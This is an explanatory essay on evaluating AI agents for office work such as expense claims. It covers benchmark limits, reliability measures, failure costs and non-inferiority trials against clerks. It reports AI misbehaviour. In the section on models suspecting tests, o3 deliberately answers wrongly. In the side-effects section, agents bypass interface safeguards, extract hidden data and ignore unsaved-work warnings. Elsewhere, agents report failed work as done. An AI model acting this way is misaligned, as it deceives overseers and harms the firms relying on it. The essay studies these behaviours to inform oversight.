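When Agents' Last Exam launched in June 2026, the strongest agent on it was GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness. That agent had scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a well-known test of command-line work, but it completed less than half of the easiest group of tasks in Agents' Last Exam and under 10% of the hardest.

Agents have improved quickly since then. Version 1.1 has 122 public tasks, and in early December GPT-6.2 Astra led with 47.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 46.9% and Qwen 4 with 46.7%. The gap between first and third is about one task. In November, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* leaderboard ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first with 45.9% and GPT-6 Astra fourth with 42.6%. Gemini 4 Carbon's average score with partial credit was 77.4%, which suggests that it nearly completed many of the tasks it failed.

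These are impressive results on work that takes experts days, and the tasks are much closer to real jobs than OSWorld's. But there are few tasks in each field. Version 1.1 has 19 in business and finance, 19 in health and medicine, and two in law. An agent that completed both legal tasks could still have a true success rate as low as 22% on similar ones, because an agent with that rate would complete both about 5% of the time (0.22 × 0.22), and 5% is the usual threshold for ruling out chance. Completing all 19 business tasks would raise that lower limit to about 85%. A claim about readiness for a particular profession would need far more tasks from that profession.

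Agents' Last Exam is also a weak test of how well an agent uses graphical interfaces. According to *OSWORLD 2.0*, graphical programs are the main tool in only 34% of the exam's public tasks. This weakness matters to a firm whose agent would have to use an old-fashioned portal, but hardly at all to someone who needs a financial model.

Rankings of the same generation of models vary more on narrower tests. On Snorkel AI's finance benchmark, Grok 4.6 ranks first with 25.1% and GLM 5.3 second with 21.2%, but GLM 5.3 came fourteenth of fifteen on Agents' Last Exam. Not every model necessarily took both tests, so GLM 5.3 may rank high in finance partly because some competitors were absent. Still, a firm that needs financial work done should look at finance results before a general ranking.

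### Comparing scores with people's judgements

These comparisons are all between benchmarks. Evidence from people who gave agents their own tasks, or paid to use agents for work, bears more directly on premise 4, but there is much less of it and most of it is old.

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let people make up their own tasks. Each user chose a Windows or Ubuntu machine, set it up with files or websites and typed an instruction. Two anonymous agents then attempted the task on identical machines. The user watched recordings of both, decided whether each had succeeded and voted for the better one. After filtering, the study had 2,201 votes on 12 agents from 2024 and 2025.

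The votes produce a rating for each agent through the Bradley–Terry model, which chess ratings also resemble. If two agents' ratings are A and B, the chance that users prefer the first is

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Claude Sonnet 4 came first with a rating of 1167. CoAct-1, an agent that writes code as well as clicking, came fifth with 1043, although its 60.1% on OSWorld-Verified was among the best results at the time. The 124-point difference means users would prefer Claude Sonnet 4 about 67% of the time. Users judged 52.0% of Claude Sonnet 4's attempts correct, compared with 41.8% of CoAct-1's.

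Wang and colleagues give a plausible explanation. CoAct-1 did well on technical tasks such as fixing code, but on general ones it often used code when clicking would have worked better, and its errors did not show on the screen. This supports the view that scripts inflate OSWorld scores, at least as a guide for users whose requests are less tidy than OSWorld's. But the evidence is thin, because CoAct-1 had only 110 votes and the 10-point gap in correctness is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

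Wang and colleagues stress the "striking ranking reversals" between their results and the benchmarks, but this seems overstated for OSWorld. The five agents in their comparison rank in the same order on OSWorld as they do among users, except that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and UI-TARS-1.5 swap places. Claude Sonnet 4 is first in both rankings and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is last. Two browser benchmarks, WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, match users' preferences less closely. Users preferred Claude 3.7 Sonnet to two agents that beat it on both benchmarks. So OSWorld predicted users' preferences fairly well for most of these agents and badly for the one that relied most on code.

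The votes also varied with how many questions the agent asked the user, which OSWorld cannot measure. Success mattered most to users and speed hardly mattered, but agents that asked one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many. The link may not be causal, because agents that ask sensible questions may be better in other ways. The users had also invented the tasks for the study, and about three-quarters of them were paid to take part, so they were not judging work that they depended on.

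#### What companies with working agents do

Few companies that run agents have relied on benchmarks, so they can offer little evidence about which ones predict success. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams whose agents were serving real users. Fifteen (75%) evaluated their agents without a benchmark set (a fixed collection of tasks with expected answers). Instead, they compared versions on live users, asked experts or collected feedback. The other five built their own sets, which were too specialised for others to reuse easily.

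The teams had practical reasons. Regulated fields had little public data, and two teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. Some had to adapt the agent to each client, so no single test would fit. Others could find out only later whether the agent had been right. For example, a mistake by an agent that helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment may become clear only when a payment is refused or a patient has to wait.

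The teams had money at stake and found other evidence more useful than benchmark scores. They did not compare scores with success, however, so this is not evidence that scores fail to predict it. One team's experience suggests why other evidence was more useful. Newer models could break a workflow the team had built around an older model's habits, so it kept both the old and new models running. A higher general score did not guarantee better results in that workflow.

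Deployed agents also worked for shorter stretches without human intervention than agents on long benchmarks. In a wider survey of 86 systems in use or on trial, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, while workflows in OSWorld 2.0 typically take hundreds. A low success rate on OSWorld 2.0 could therefore understate how useful an agent would be under close supervision. The survey data come from April to November 2025, and companies may allow agents more freedom now. Pan and colleagues also looked mainly for successful deployments, so their study cannot show how these differed from failed ones.

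#### Reading the agent's records

A firm without time for a long trial can learn more from a benchmark by reading the logs of what the agent did. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends studying the full record of each attempt, including the agent's instructions, reasoning, actions and final grade.

One analysis of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, removed flawed tasks and then examined 13 in which the simulated customer presses for something the airline's rules forbid. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar benchmark scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. An airline that compared only the scores would have missed this difference.

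People would still need to read records even if benchmarks improved. A benchmark could count improper refunds, but only after somebody had thought of them, and reading records is how people find out what to count. A practical objection is that long records take a lot of reading, and the AI models that usually do it make mistakes of their own. Kirgis and colleagues reply that recognising one kind of behaviour in a record is much easier than doing the task, and that people can check a sample of the models' labels. For a firm with one job in mind, even fifty attempts at its own expense claims would be worth reading in full.

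#### Accepted code and saved time

The best evidence on whether work that passes a test is good enough to use comes from software development. SWE-bench, a popular benchmark, gives agents real problems from open-source projects and runs automatic tests on their solutions. METR asked people who maintain such projects to review agents' solutions as if deciding whether to accept them. Kirgis and colleagues report that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that had passed the tests.

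Some rejections reflect differences of taste, since the maintainers approved only about two-thirds of the human solutions METR showed them, all of which the projects had previously accepted. METR allowed for this in its estimate, so the gap between passing tests and being acceptable is real, at least for the 2024 and 2025 agents in the study. An earlier METR study suggests what was missing. On 18 tasks from two large projects, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to use without changes, often because it lacked documentation or proper tests of its own.

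METR also ran a randomised trial in early 2025 to measure whether AI saves people time. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed on about half. They took 19% longer with the tools, although they believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20% faster. Models already scored highly on programming benchmarks at the time.

The result no longer describes current tools. In February 2026, METR published early figures from a second trial. Developers from the first trial were now about 18% faster with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and new recruits were about 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many developers refused to do some of their tasks without AI and so kept those tasks out of the trial.

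These trials measure people working with AI, while premise 4 concerns an agent working alone, and neither trial involves ordinary office software. They do show that, for a while, AI scored high on tidy programming tasks without benefiting experts working on their own projects. An expense clerk with ten years' experience also knows the job well, so the firm might find that correcting an agent takes longer than filing the claim.

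### Models that suspect a test

Any prediction based on a test assumes that the agent works the same way when it isn't being tested. This is becoming harder to check. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example when it has a chance to break a rule.

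The finding matters most for tests of good behaviour, since a model that detects signs of a test can behave better than it otherwise would. Competence is harder to fake, because detecting a test does not by itself enable an agent to file a correct expense claim. A pass therefore remains good evidence that the agent can do the task, unless it found the answers or exploited the grader.

The score could still make an agent look more or less competent than it is at work. The agent might check its work more carefully in a test than in the four-hundredth claim of the week, or it might do badly in the test on purpose. Kirgis and colleagues mention a test in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly, because scoring too well would be penalised.

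The 96% figure does not show that either happened with Mythos 5.2. A model can consider that a situation might be a test without concluding that it is one, or conclude that it is one without acting on it. The figure also comes from alignment scenarios, which may look more artificial than a spreadsheet task. And it would mean little if the model considered the possibility just as often during ordinary work. The model could use the suspicion to behave differently in tests if it arose in 5% of real jobs, but not if it arose in 90%, because it would then hardly distinguish tests from work.

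To check whether an agent performs differently when it suspects it is being tested, a firm can take expense claims the agent has already filed in ordinary work, give it similar claims in an obvious test, and have the same person grade both sets without knowing which is which. If the success rates match, the agent's suspicions have probably not affected its competence at this job.

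## Reliability and the cost of failures

Premise 5 of the argument for deployment is that the agent's failures are no more frequent or serious than a person's. A success rate doesn't show how serious the failures are, or whether an agent that files a claim correctly once would file the same claim correctly again.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers test repeatability by giving an agent the same task several times. They summarise the results with two measures that have confusingly similar names. The first, pass@k, comes from tests of models that write code, and is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. Researchers introduced it in 2024 with τ-bench, the customer service benchmark. If an agent has the same chance p of completing a task each time, and the attempts are independent, then for that task

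pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

A benchmark's result is the average over its tasks. Nobody knows p, so researchers run each task n times, count the c successes, and work out what share of all possible sets of k runs contains only successes. This is the estimate that Kirgis and colleagues use:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from c. If an agent passes a task in 8 runs out of 10, then 56 of the 120 possible sets of three runs are all successes, so pass^3 is 47%. Its pass@3 is 100%, because only two runs failed and any set of three must include a success.

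Suppose two agents each complete 95% of tasks on average. The first has a 95% chance of completing any task and fails at random, so its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, is only 66% (0.95⁸). The second always fails the same five tasks in every hundred and completes the rest. Its pass^8 is 95%, and anyone who knows which five tasks it fails can predict every result.

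The choice of agent depends on the work. If failures are harmless and easy to spot, random failures are better, because a second attempt brings the success rate to 99.75%, while an agent with fixed failures would fail again. If a failure means a wrong payment, a second attempt comes too late. Fixed failures are then easier to manage, as long as the firm can recognise the difficult claims in advance and send them to a clerk. It can easily recognise claims in foreign currencies, but not claims with forged receipts.

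### What repeated runs have found

Real agents fall between these two extremes. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran agents repeatedly on OSWorld. Simular's Agent S3, using GPT-5, completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% all ten times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 70.2% of tasks on average and 61.2% all three times it tried them. If it had had a 70.2% chance of success on every task, it would have completed only 35% all three times. Most of its failures were therefore on tasks it failed repeatedly.

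The researchers also looked for causes of the unreliability. Removing the randomness from how a model chooses its words made two smaller models more consistent and a third model less consistent. Cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 from 61.2% to 55.7%. Rewriting the instructions to spell out what the grader required raised it from 61.2% to 67.3%, and raised GPT-5's from 45.4% to 57.6%. Some of the unreliability therefore came from vague requests that an agent interpreted differently each time. Clearer instructions could also help a firm, but the researchers could use the grader's code to work out what to clarify, and a firm has no such code for expense claims.

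Results from more recent models show how much a single success rate can leave out. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking, updating an insurance claim or giving an employee access to an application. The agent talks to a simulated customer or employee and changes records through software tools instead of a screen. It passes only if the final records are right and it has changed nothing else. Each agent attempted every task 20 times.

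| Agent | Average success rate | Tasks completed all 20 times | Share of successes that came from those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 71% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 21% |

Astra and Kimi K3 have almost the same average score, but the number of tasks Astra completed on every attempt was well over twice Kimi K3's. Kimi K3 completed 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but its results were mixed on about three-quarters of them. A firm might do very well with Kimi K3 if it could check each result cheaply and try again. If it could not check, it would be much safer giving Astra the kinds of task that Astra always completes.

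Repeating a test can also show that results on individual tasks vary even when the average is stable. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that, across 50 repeated tasks, the share with varying results ranged from 18% for a GPT Sol model to 46% for a Claude Sonnet model. Tasks recorded as passes tended to score lower when repeated, and those recorded as failures tended to score higher. These changes nearly cancelled out, so each model's average hardly moved. A firm that reran a benchmark and got the same overall score might wrongly conclude that the individual results were stable.

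Consistency also depends on the kind of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which covers multi-stage analysis, gave agents three attempts at each task. In one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three attempts at every task it completed at least once. In another group, 11 of the 13 agents did not complete any task on all three attempts, and the best agent completed 11% of tasks all three times.

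Faulty grading also lowers pass^k, because an agent cannot pass an impossible task even once. When Kirgis and colleagues removed 25 flawed tasks from the 50 in τ-bench's airline section, the average pass^5 of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. This is nearly the doubling we would expect if no agent had ever passed a flawed task five times in a row.

### Whether reliability rises with accuracy

If more accurate agents were automatically more reliable, firms could skip most of this testing. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, examined the question using ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill. They divided reliability into four dimensions and measured them in twelve ways:

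- consistency: whether repeated runs end the same way, take similar steps and cost similar amounts
- robustness: whether the agent copes when a tool fails, a data format changes or someone rewords the request
- predictability: whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and is higher when it succeeds
- safety: how often the agent breaks rules such as checking a customer's identity, and how serious the violations are

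The study tested 15 models, from early 2024's GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, running each task five times. The tasks were 165 general assistant problems from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 τ-bench airline tasks that an earlier audit had found sound. Accuracy rose quickly over those two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Recent models were better at judging how confident to be and broke fewer rules, but they were hardly more consistent, and many still did worse when someone reworded the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

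The result for consistency depends partly on the formula, which for each task is

(2p − 1)²

This consistency measure gives 1 to a task the agent always completes or always fails, and 0 to a task it completes half the time. An agent that used to fail a hard task every time and now completes it half the time therefore scores lower, although most employers would prefer it. As agents start to complete tasks they used to fail, their consistency can stay flat even though there are more tasks they complete on every attempt. By contrast, pass^k cannot fall when an agent's chance of success on a task goes up.

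There is good evidence of progress on pass^k. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in all 20 attempts on 47.5% of the business tasks, more than the 32.1% that Claude Opus 4.6, released earlier in 2026, completed in an average attempt. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that, of five OpenAI models reproducing published research from its code, the most accurate was also the most consistent.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate study because no current agent is close to perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. They are responding to the view that a sufficiently capable agent would never fail, and they accept that perfect accuracy would bring perfect consistency. The difference between Astra and Kimi K3 supports them, since it shows that two agents with the same accuracy, well below 100%, can differ greatly in reliability.

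None of this settles premise 5, which compares agents with people. Rabanser et al. and Li et al. repeated their tasks only with agents, and OSWorld's human baseline appears to rest on one attempt per task. People are inconsistent too, especially when tired or bored. Agents clearly vary from one run to the next, but nobody has shown that they vary more than clerks do.

### What a clean record can prove

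For failures that are rare but expensive, even a perfect test result can be weak evidence. After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate f comes from the same calculation as for the two legal tasks in Agents' Last Exam:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

For small f, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

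No agent has yet completed all of OSWorld's usual 361 tasks. Even a perfect score would rule out only failure rates above about 0.83%, which is 83 failures a month for a firm that handles 10,000 claims a month. A single failure would raise that limit to about 1.3%. To show that an agent wrongly pays fewer than 1 claim in 10,000, the firm would need about 30,000 trials without an error, which would mean checking every claim for three months.

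The trials also have to be independent and resemble the work the agent will do. Running 18 claims 20 times each gives 360 results, but the firm learns much less from them than it would from 360 different claims. If a new kind of receipt appears in March, a clean record from January and February is no evidence of how the agent will handle it.

Some industries require failure rates too low to establish by testing alone. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take about three billion failure-free hours. Engineers can establish such a rate by testing individual parts and analysing how they fail and what backs them up. This is much harder for a language model, because its developers did not design its behaviour part by part.

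A firm has less to prove about an agent's reliability if it limits how much a failure can cost. For example, if the agent needs approval to send a payment above $200, the firm no longer has to prove that a $2,000 mistake is almost impossible.

### Putting a price on failures

Expected loss combines how often failures happen with how much they cost. For each kind of failure, multiply its frequency by its severity, then add up the results:

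expected loss = f₁s₁ + f₂s₂ + …

Suppose a firm has 10,000 expense claims a month and can choose between two agents. Each claim an agent hands back costs $6 of a clerk's time, and each wrong payment costs $2,000. These numbers are invented, but the large difference between the two costs is realistic.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims completed correctly | 9,500 (95%) | 9,700 (97%) |
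| Claims handed back, at $6 each | 500 | 290 |
| Claims paid wrongly, at $2,000 each | 0 | 10 |
| Monthly cost of failures | $3,000 | $21,740 |

Agent B has the higher success rate, but its failures cost seven times as much as agent A's. It saves $1,260 by handing back fewer claims but loses $20,000 on ten wrong payments. To match agent A's cost, it could wrongly pay at most about 0.6 claims a month, or one in 16,600. By the rule of three, showing that its rate of wrong payments is that low would take about 50,000 trials with none.

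An ordinary benchmark would probably not show the difference. Agent B pays one claim in a thousand wrongly, so it has a 70% chance of making no wrong payments in a test of 361 claims. In that case, the firm would see only that B completed more claims.

Premise 5 could still be true of agent B. If the firm's clerks now wrongly pay 12 claims a month, their mistakes cost $24,000, which is more than B's failures cost. The firm should still choose A, because premise 5 compares an agent only with the staff, not with the other agents available.

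#### Knowing when to hand work back

Agent A is cheap because it identifies the claims it can't handle, which not every agent does. In Artificial Analysis's office tests, agents reported the work as done in most of the attempts that lost points. An agent can also report too little confidence. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, the five OpenAI models succeeded in 93% of runs but gave an average confidence of only 32.1%. If a firm sent a clerk every result with a stated confidence below 50%, the clerk would probably check a great deal of correct work.

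Low confidence is less of a problem if the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose agent B gives each completed claim a confidence score, and eight of its ten wrong payments are among the 500 claims with the lowest scores. If a clerk can check a claim for $2, checking those 500 would cost $1,000 and save $16,000. Checking all 9,710 would cost $19,420 and save $20,000, a net gain of only $580. Rabanser and colleagues call the ability to rank results this way "discrimination". In recent models it improved on τ-bench but not clearly on GAIA, and in some of the newest models it got worse.

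#### Rare and very large losses

Two agents with the same expected loss can pose very different risks. An agent that makes ten wrong payments of $2,000 each month loses the firm $20,000 a month. An agent with a 1% chance each month of making a $2 million mistake has the same expected monthly loss, but there is an 89% chance that it would go a whole year without making one. The firm's records would show no losses from the second agent until the mistake that ruined the firm. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), agents' failures commonly follow this pattern, in which most do little harm and a few are catastrophic.

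Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would look good on average. Likewise, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends reporting the frequency and severity of errors separately, and setting the minimum acceptable results before testing. Adding up expected losses in dollars is reasonable for small, frequent mistakes that a firm can cover from its budget. For a loss that could close the firm, managers also need to know how likely it is and whether they can make it impossible.

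### Side effects that researchers have measured

Frequencies and costs like those of agents A and B are hard to find for real agents, because most benchmarks record only whether the agent passed. The business tasks that Li and colleagues used are a partial exception, because the researchers sorted failed attempts by the main thing that went wrong. Changes to the records that didn't meet the task's requirements, such as updating the wrong customer, accounted for 2.0% of Claude Opus 5's failures and 8.3% of GPT-5.4's. The two models have similar success rates, 66.5% and 65.4%, but these shares imply wrong changes in about 0.7% of Opus 5's attempts and 2.9% of GPT-5.4's. Both figures could be too low, since each failed attempt has only one label, and some agents that failed to recover from a tool error may also have left bad records.

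Rabanser and colleagues also graded violations by severity. On τ-bench, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Serious violations were rare, and recent models committed fewer violations overall. But their scale weights a high-severity violation only four times as heavily as a low-severity one (1 versus 0.25), while in the expense example a wrong payment costs 333 times as much as a claim handed back. A firm would have to replace the weights with its own costs before using the scores.

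An agent can also do damage on a desktop whether or not it completes the task. *OSWORLD 2.0* checks some of its workflows for such side effects. In one, an agent published a software project and exposed a secret access key that someone had left in a file. In another, an agent noticed that the machine had only about 398 megabytes of free space, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway and filled the disk. One agent repeatedly forced LibreOffice to close and ignored warnings about recovering unsaved documents. A clerk might make any of these mistakes, but most clerks would stop at the warning about unsaved work.

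In 216 runs, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of tasks and extracted hidden data from applications in about 14%. An interface often contains safeguards, such as a confirmation box or a locked field, and an agent that bypasses it may skip them. These percentages do not measure rates of harm.

Newer models behave better on the tests that developers publish. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra caused harmful or unintended outcomes 2.4% of the time on an internal computer-use safety benchmark, compared with 22.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 11.5% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI chose tasks that tend to provoke misbehaviour, so Astra's rate in ordinary office work should be lower than 2.4%.

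The comparison between developers is also rough. OpenAI ran all the models in a simple harness without the confirmation steps its customers normally get, and the developers' own safeguards and computer tools still differed. The improvement from Sol to Astra is more convincing because both are OpenAI models, though it would be exaggerated if OpenAI had picked tasks on which Sol was known to misbehave. The figures predate GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November.

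OpenAI also tested both models with Auto-review, a safeguard that checks an agent's actions and can refuse them. This cut Sol's rate of bad outcomes from 22.0% to 4.3%, but Astra's only from 2.4% to 1.8%. If the safeguard had stopped the same share of Astra's bad outcomes as of Sol's, Astra's rate would have fallen to about 0.5%. The mistakes that remain in a better model may be ones the safeguard also tends to miss. A firm therefore cannot assume that a better model and a good safeguard will each reduce its losses as much when combined as they did separately.

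### When copies fail together

A firm that replaces ten clerks with ten copies of one agent also changes how failures are spread. Suppose an airline changes the layout of its receipts. If each clerk independently has a 10% chance of misreading the new layout, and each clerk who does costs the firm $20,000 in wrong payments before anyone notices, the expected loss is $20,000. If the agent has the same 10% chance and every copy makes the same mistake, the expected loss is still $20,000, but the firm now has a 10% chance of losing $200,000.

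The chance that all ten get it wrong is one in ten billion for the clerks and one in ten for the copies. But the copies also have a 90% chance of causing no loss, compared with 35% for the clerks. In most cases the agent would look better than the staff, and a manager with only a few months of records could easily underestimate its risk.

Real copies of a model are not perfectly alike, since the same model can succeed on one run and fail on the next, but they tend to agree. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, differences between tasks accounted for 78% of the variation in the Claude Sonnet model's scores, and differences between runs of the same task for only 22%. Some of this agreement would appear among people too, because some tasks are hard for everyone. Clerks can also share a fault if they all learned from the same mistaken manual. But unlike copies of a model, they don't share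 a single set of habits that carries over to situations no manual covers.

Checking is also less effective when the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose an agent pays one claim in a thousand wrongly, and a person reviewing its work catches nine out of ten of those mistakes. Only one claim in ten thousand is then paid wrongly. If the checker is another copy of the agent and misreads receipts in the same way, it may catch none of the mistakes. A person or a model from another developer is more likely to notice them, though different models can have faults in common.

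The usual reply is that a shared fault can also be corrected everywhere at once. If ten copies of an agent misread an airline's receipts, one new instruction may fix them all and will also apply to any copies the firm adds later, whereas ten clerks with different bad habits have to be corrected individually. A fault that keeps producing the same mistake is also easier to spot than ten unrelated faults.

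The cost of a fault depends on how quickly somebody notices it. If a firm processes 500 claims per working day and a fault causes a $2,000 wrong payment on 1% of them, it loses $10,000 a day. The loss is $20,000 if the firm finds the fault after two days and $200,000 if it finds it after a month of 20 working days. A clerk who checks 50 randomly chosen claims a day has about a 40% chance of catching at least one of that day's mistakes. At $2 a check, this costs $100 a day. Delay matters even more to an insurer that covers many firms using the same model, because they could all have losses at once.

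An update can also introduce a fault in every copy of the model at once. For example, a new version may fix the problem with receipts but start misreading hotel bills. The firm can reduce this risk by keeping a set of old claims with known answers, including every kind that has caused trouble, and testing each new version on them before it handles real payments.

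## Testing an agent against the people who now do the job

To find out whether an agent can file expense claims as well as its clerks do, a firm can give both the same kind of claims and compare the results. The clerks then replace OSWorld's students as the human baseline, and the firm's own claims replace the benchmark tasks.

ExpenseFlow, the expense-claim workflow in *OSWORLD 2.0*, is a fair example of the work. The claim covers a conference and a talk at Stanford, and each expense needs an account code from the travel policy, such as 10120 for conference airfare. One receipt lists $1,846.00 for four nights, a service fee of $260.61 and $247.38 in tax, and the agent must pick out the total of $2,353.99. In the published run, the agent took 493 steps and earned a partial score of 0.76. It got the location for a daily allowance wrong and left a few images out of the attachments.

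A wrong location can change how much the employee receives, while a missing image may require only an email to fix. The firm has to decide how to count such mistakes before it sees any results.

### Setting up the trial

The firm first defines the work, for example as handling conference travel claims, from the arrival of the employee's documents to the submission of the report. It also lists the claims the agent will never handle, such as those under investigation for fraud. Clerks must be able to recognise these exclusions when a claim arrives. "Complicated claims" is not a suitable exclusion, because people often discover that a claim is complicated only after working on it, and removing such claims afterwards would make the agent's results look better than they are.

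The firm then draws a random sample of last year's claims, including ones that clerks sent back or employees abandoned, and restores each to the state it was in when it arrived. This includes removing any finished report for the claim from the system. The ExpenseFlow agent is supposed to open an old report to find the employee's details, and it could copy the answers if it opened the finished one.

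A random half of the claims go to clerks who have not seen them, and the other half go to the agent. The clerks work with their usual software and workload, and the agent has the model version, harness and permissions it would have in real use. If a clerk or the agent needs to ask the employee something, the same person answers from the same file. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents as office colleagues, includes a comparison of this kind. Professionals did eight of the agents' tasks, and their work was graded on the same checks.

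Graders should not know who filed which claim. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), a small trial at one company, the only assessor was the team lead, who knew which solutions had been produced with the agent. The researchers acknowledged this weakness and added a program that independently checked the solutions against the company's programming standards. The expense firm can put all claims into one format, remove names and times, and shuffle them. It can also ask graders to guess who filed each claim. If they are right much more than half the time, the claims still contain clues about which ones the agent filed.

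Graders also need a written list of what counts as an error, because they may notice a fault and excuse it. On 56 *CoworkerBench* checks that all reviewers had rated fair, a judge called the fault a problem but excused it in 14% of 2,482 cases.

Severe errors, such as paying the wrong person, need a separate count. Even if the trial found none in 1,500 claims, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on their rate at about 0.2%, or 20 a month at a firm that handles 10,000 claims a month. The trial therefore cannot replace limits on what the agent can pay out.

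### The non-inferiority test

A non-inferiority test is a trial designed to show that one option is not worse than another by more than a margin fixed in advance. Medical researchers use it to compare a new treatment with an established one. Suppose the firm will accept an error rate less than 2 percentage points above the clerks'. The test starts from the assumption that the agent is at least 2 points worse, and the agent passes only if the results are strong enough to reject that assumption:

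(pₐ − pₛ) + 1.96 √[pₐ(1 − pₐ)/nₐ + pₛ(1 − pₛ)/nₛ] < m

Here pₐ and pₛ are the error rates of the agent and the staff, nₐ and nₛ are the numbers of claims, and m is the margin. The left side is the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference in error rates. An agent whose true error rate is 2 points higher than the staff's has about a 2.5% chance of passing, so this is called a one-sided test at 2.5% significance.

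If the clerks make 60 errors in 1,500 claims (4.0%) and the agent makes 66 (4.4%), the upper limit on the difference in error rates is 1.8 points and the agent passes. If the agent makes 72 errors (4.8%), the limit is 2.3 points and it fails, even though its observed error rate is only 0.8 points above the clerks'.

This is very different from finding no significant difference. "A difference test cannot show that two groups are the same," according to *Humans vs. Machines* (2026), a study of agents and people doing software reverse engineering. Suppose the firm tests only 100 claims on each side, and the clerks get 4 wrong and the agent 8. The difference is not statistically significant, but the agent could be more than 10 points worse. The easiest way to get a nonsignificant result is to run a careless trial. In a very large trial, the agent can be significantly worse than the clerks but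 still well within the margin, as with 20,000 claims on each side and error rates of 4.0% for the clerks and 4.5% for the agent.

The firm has to set the margin before the trial, since almost any agent would pass if the firm could set the margin after seeing the results. The margin should also reflect how much harm errors cause. *Operon-S1* (2026), a study of a controller for biomedical agents, instead bases its margin on how much the baseline's results vary from run to run. In an expense trial, that rule would allow the agent more errors if the staff were less consistent.

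*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) used a non-inferiority test to compare a sales agent with human staff on 20 websites. Software randomly assigned visitors to the agent or the staff. Of the visitors who started a chat, 11.26% of those with the agent bought, booked or became a qualified lead, compared with 11.20% of those with staff. The agent passed the test. The abstract gives a margin of 7%, presumably 7% of the staff's rate, or about 0.8 percentage points.

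The result is encouraging, but Tannenbaum works for the company that makes the agent. Also, the software randomised all visitors, but the comparison includes only those who chose to chat. If the agent and the staff attracted different kinds of customer, the two groups were no longer alike. Two of Tannenbaum's precautions are still worth copying. The company froze the model a week before the trial and tested the assignment and measurement software for two months with no agent running.

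### How many claims the trial needs

The number of claims needed in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² [pₐ(1 − pₐ) + pₛ(1 − pₛ)] / (m − (pₐ − pₛ))²

where z₁ is 1.96, for one-sided 2.5% significance, and z₂ is 0.84, for 80% power. Power is the chance that the agent passes if its true error rate is the one assumed. If the agent and the staff both make errors on 4% of claims and the margin is 2 points, then

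n = 2.80² × (0.0384 + 0.0384) / 0.02² ≈ 1,500

The trial therefore needs about 1,500 claims in each group, and an agent exactly as good as the staff would still fail one time in five. Halving the margin to 1 point would quadruple the number to about 6,000. The agent's true error rate also makes a big difference:

| Agent's true error rate (staff 4%, margin 2 points) | Claims needed in each group |
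|---|---|
| 3% | about 590 |
| 4% | about 1,500 |
| 4.5% | about 2,840 |
| 5% | about 6,740 |

The firm may need fewer claims for the test if the agent and the clerks handle the same ones. When half of each side's errors are on claims the other side also gets wrong, about 785 claims are enough, though both sides must process every one.

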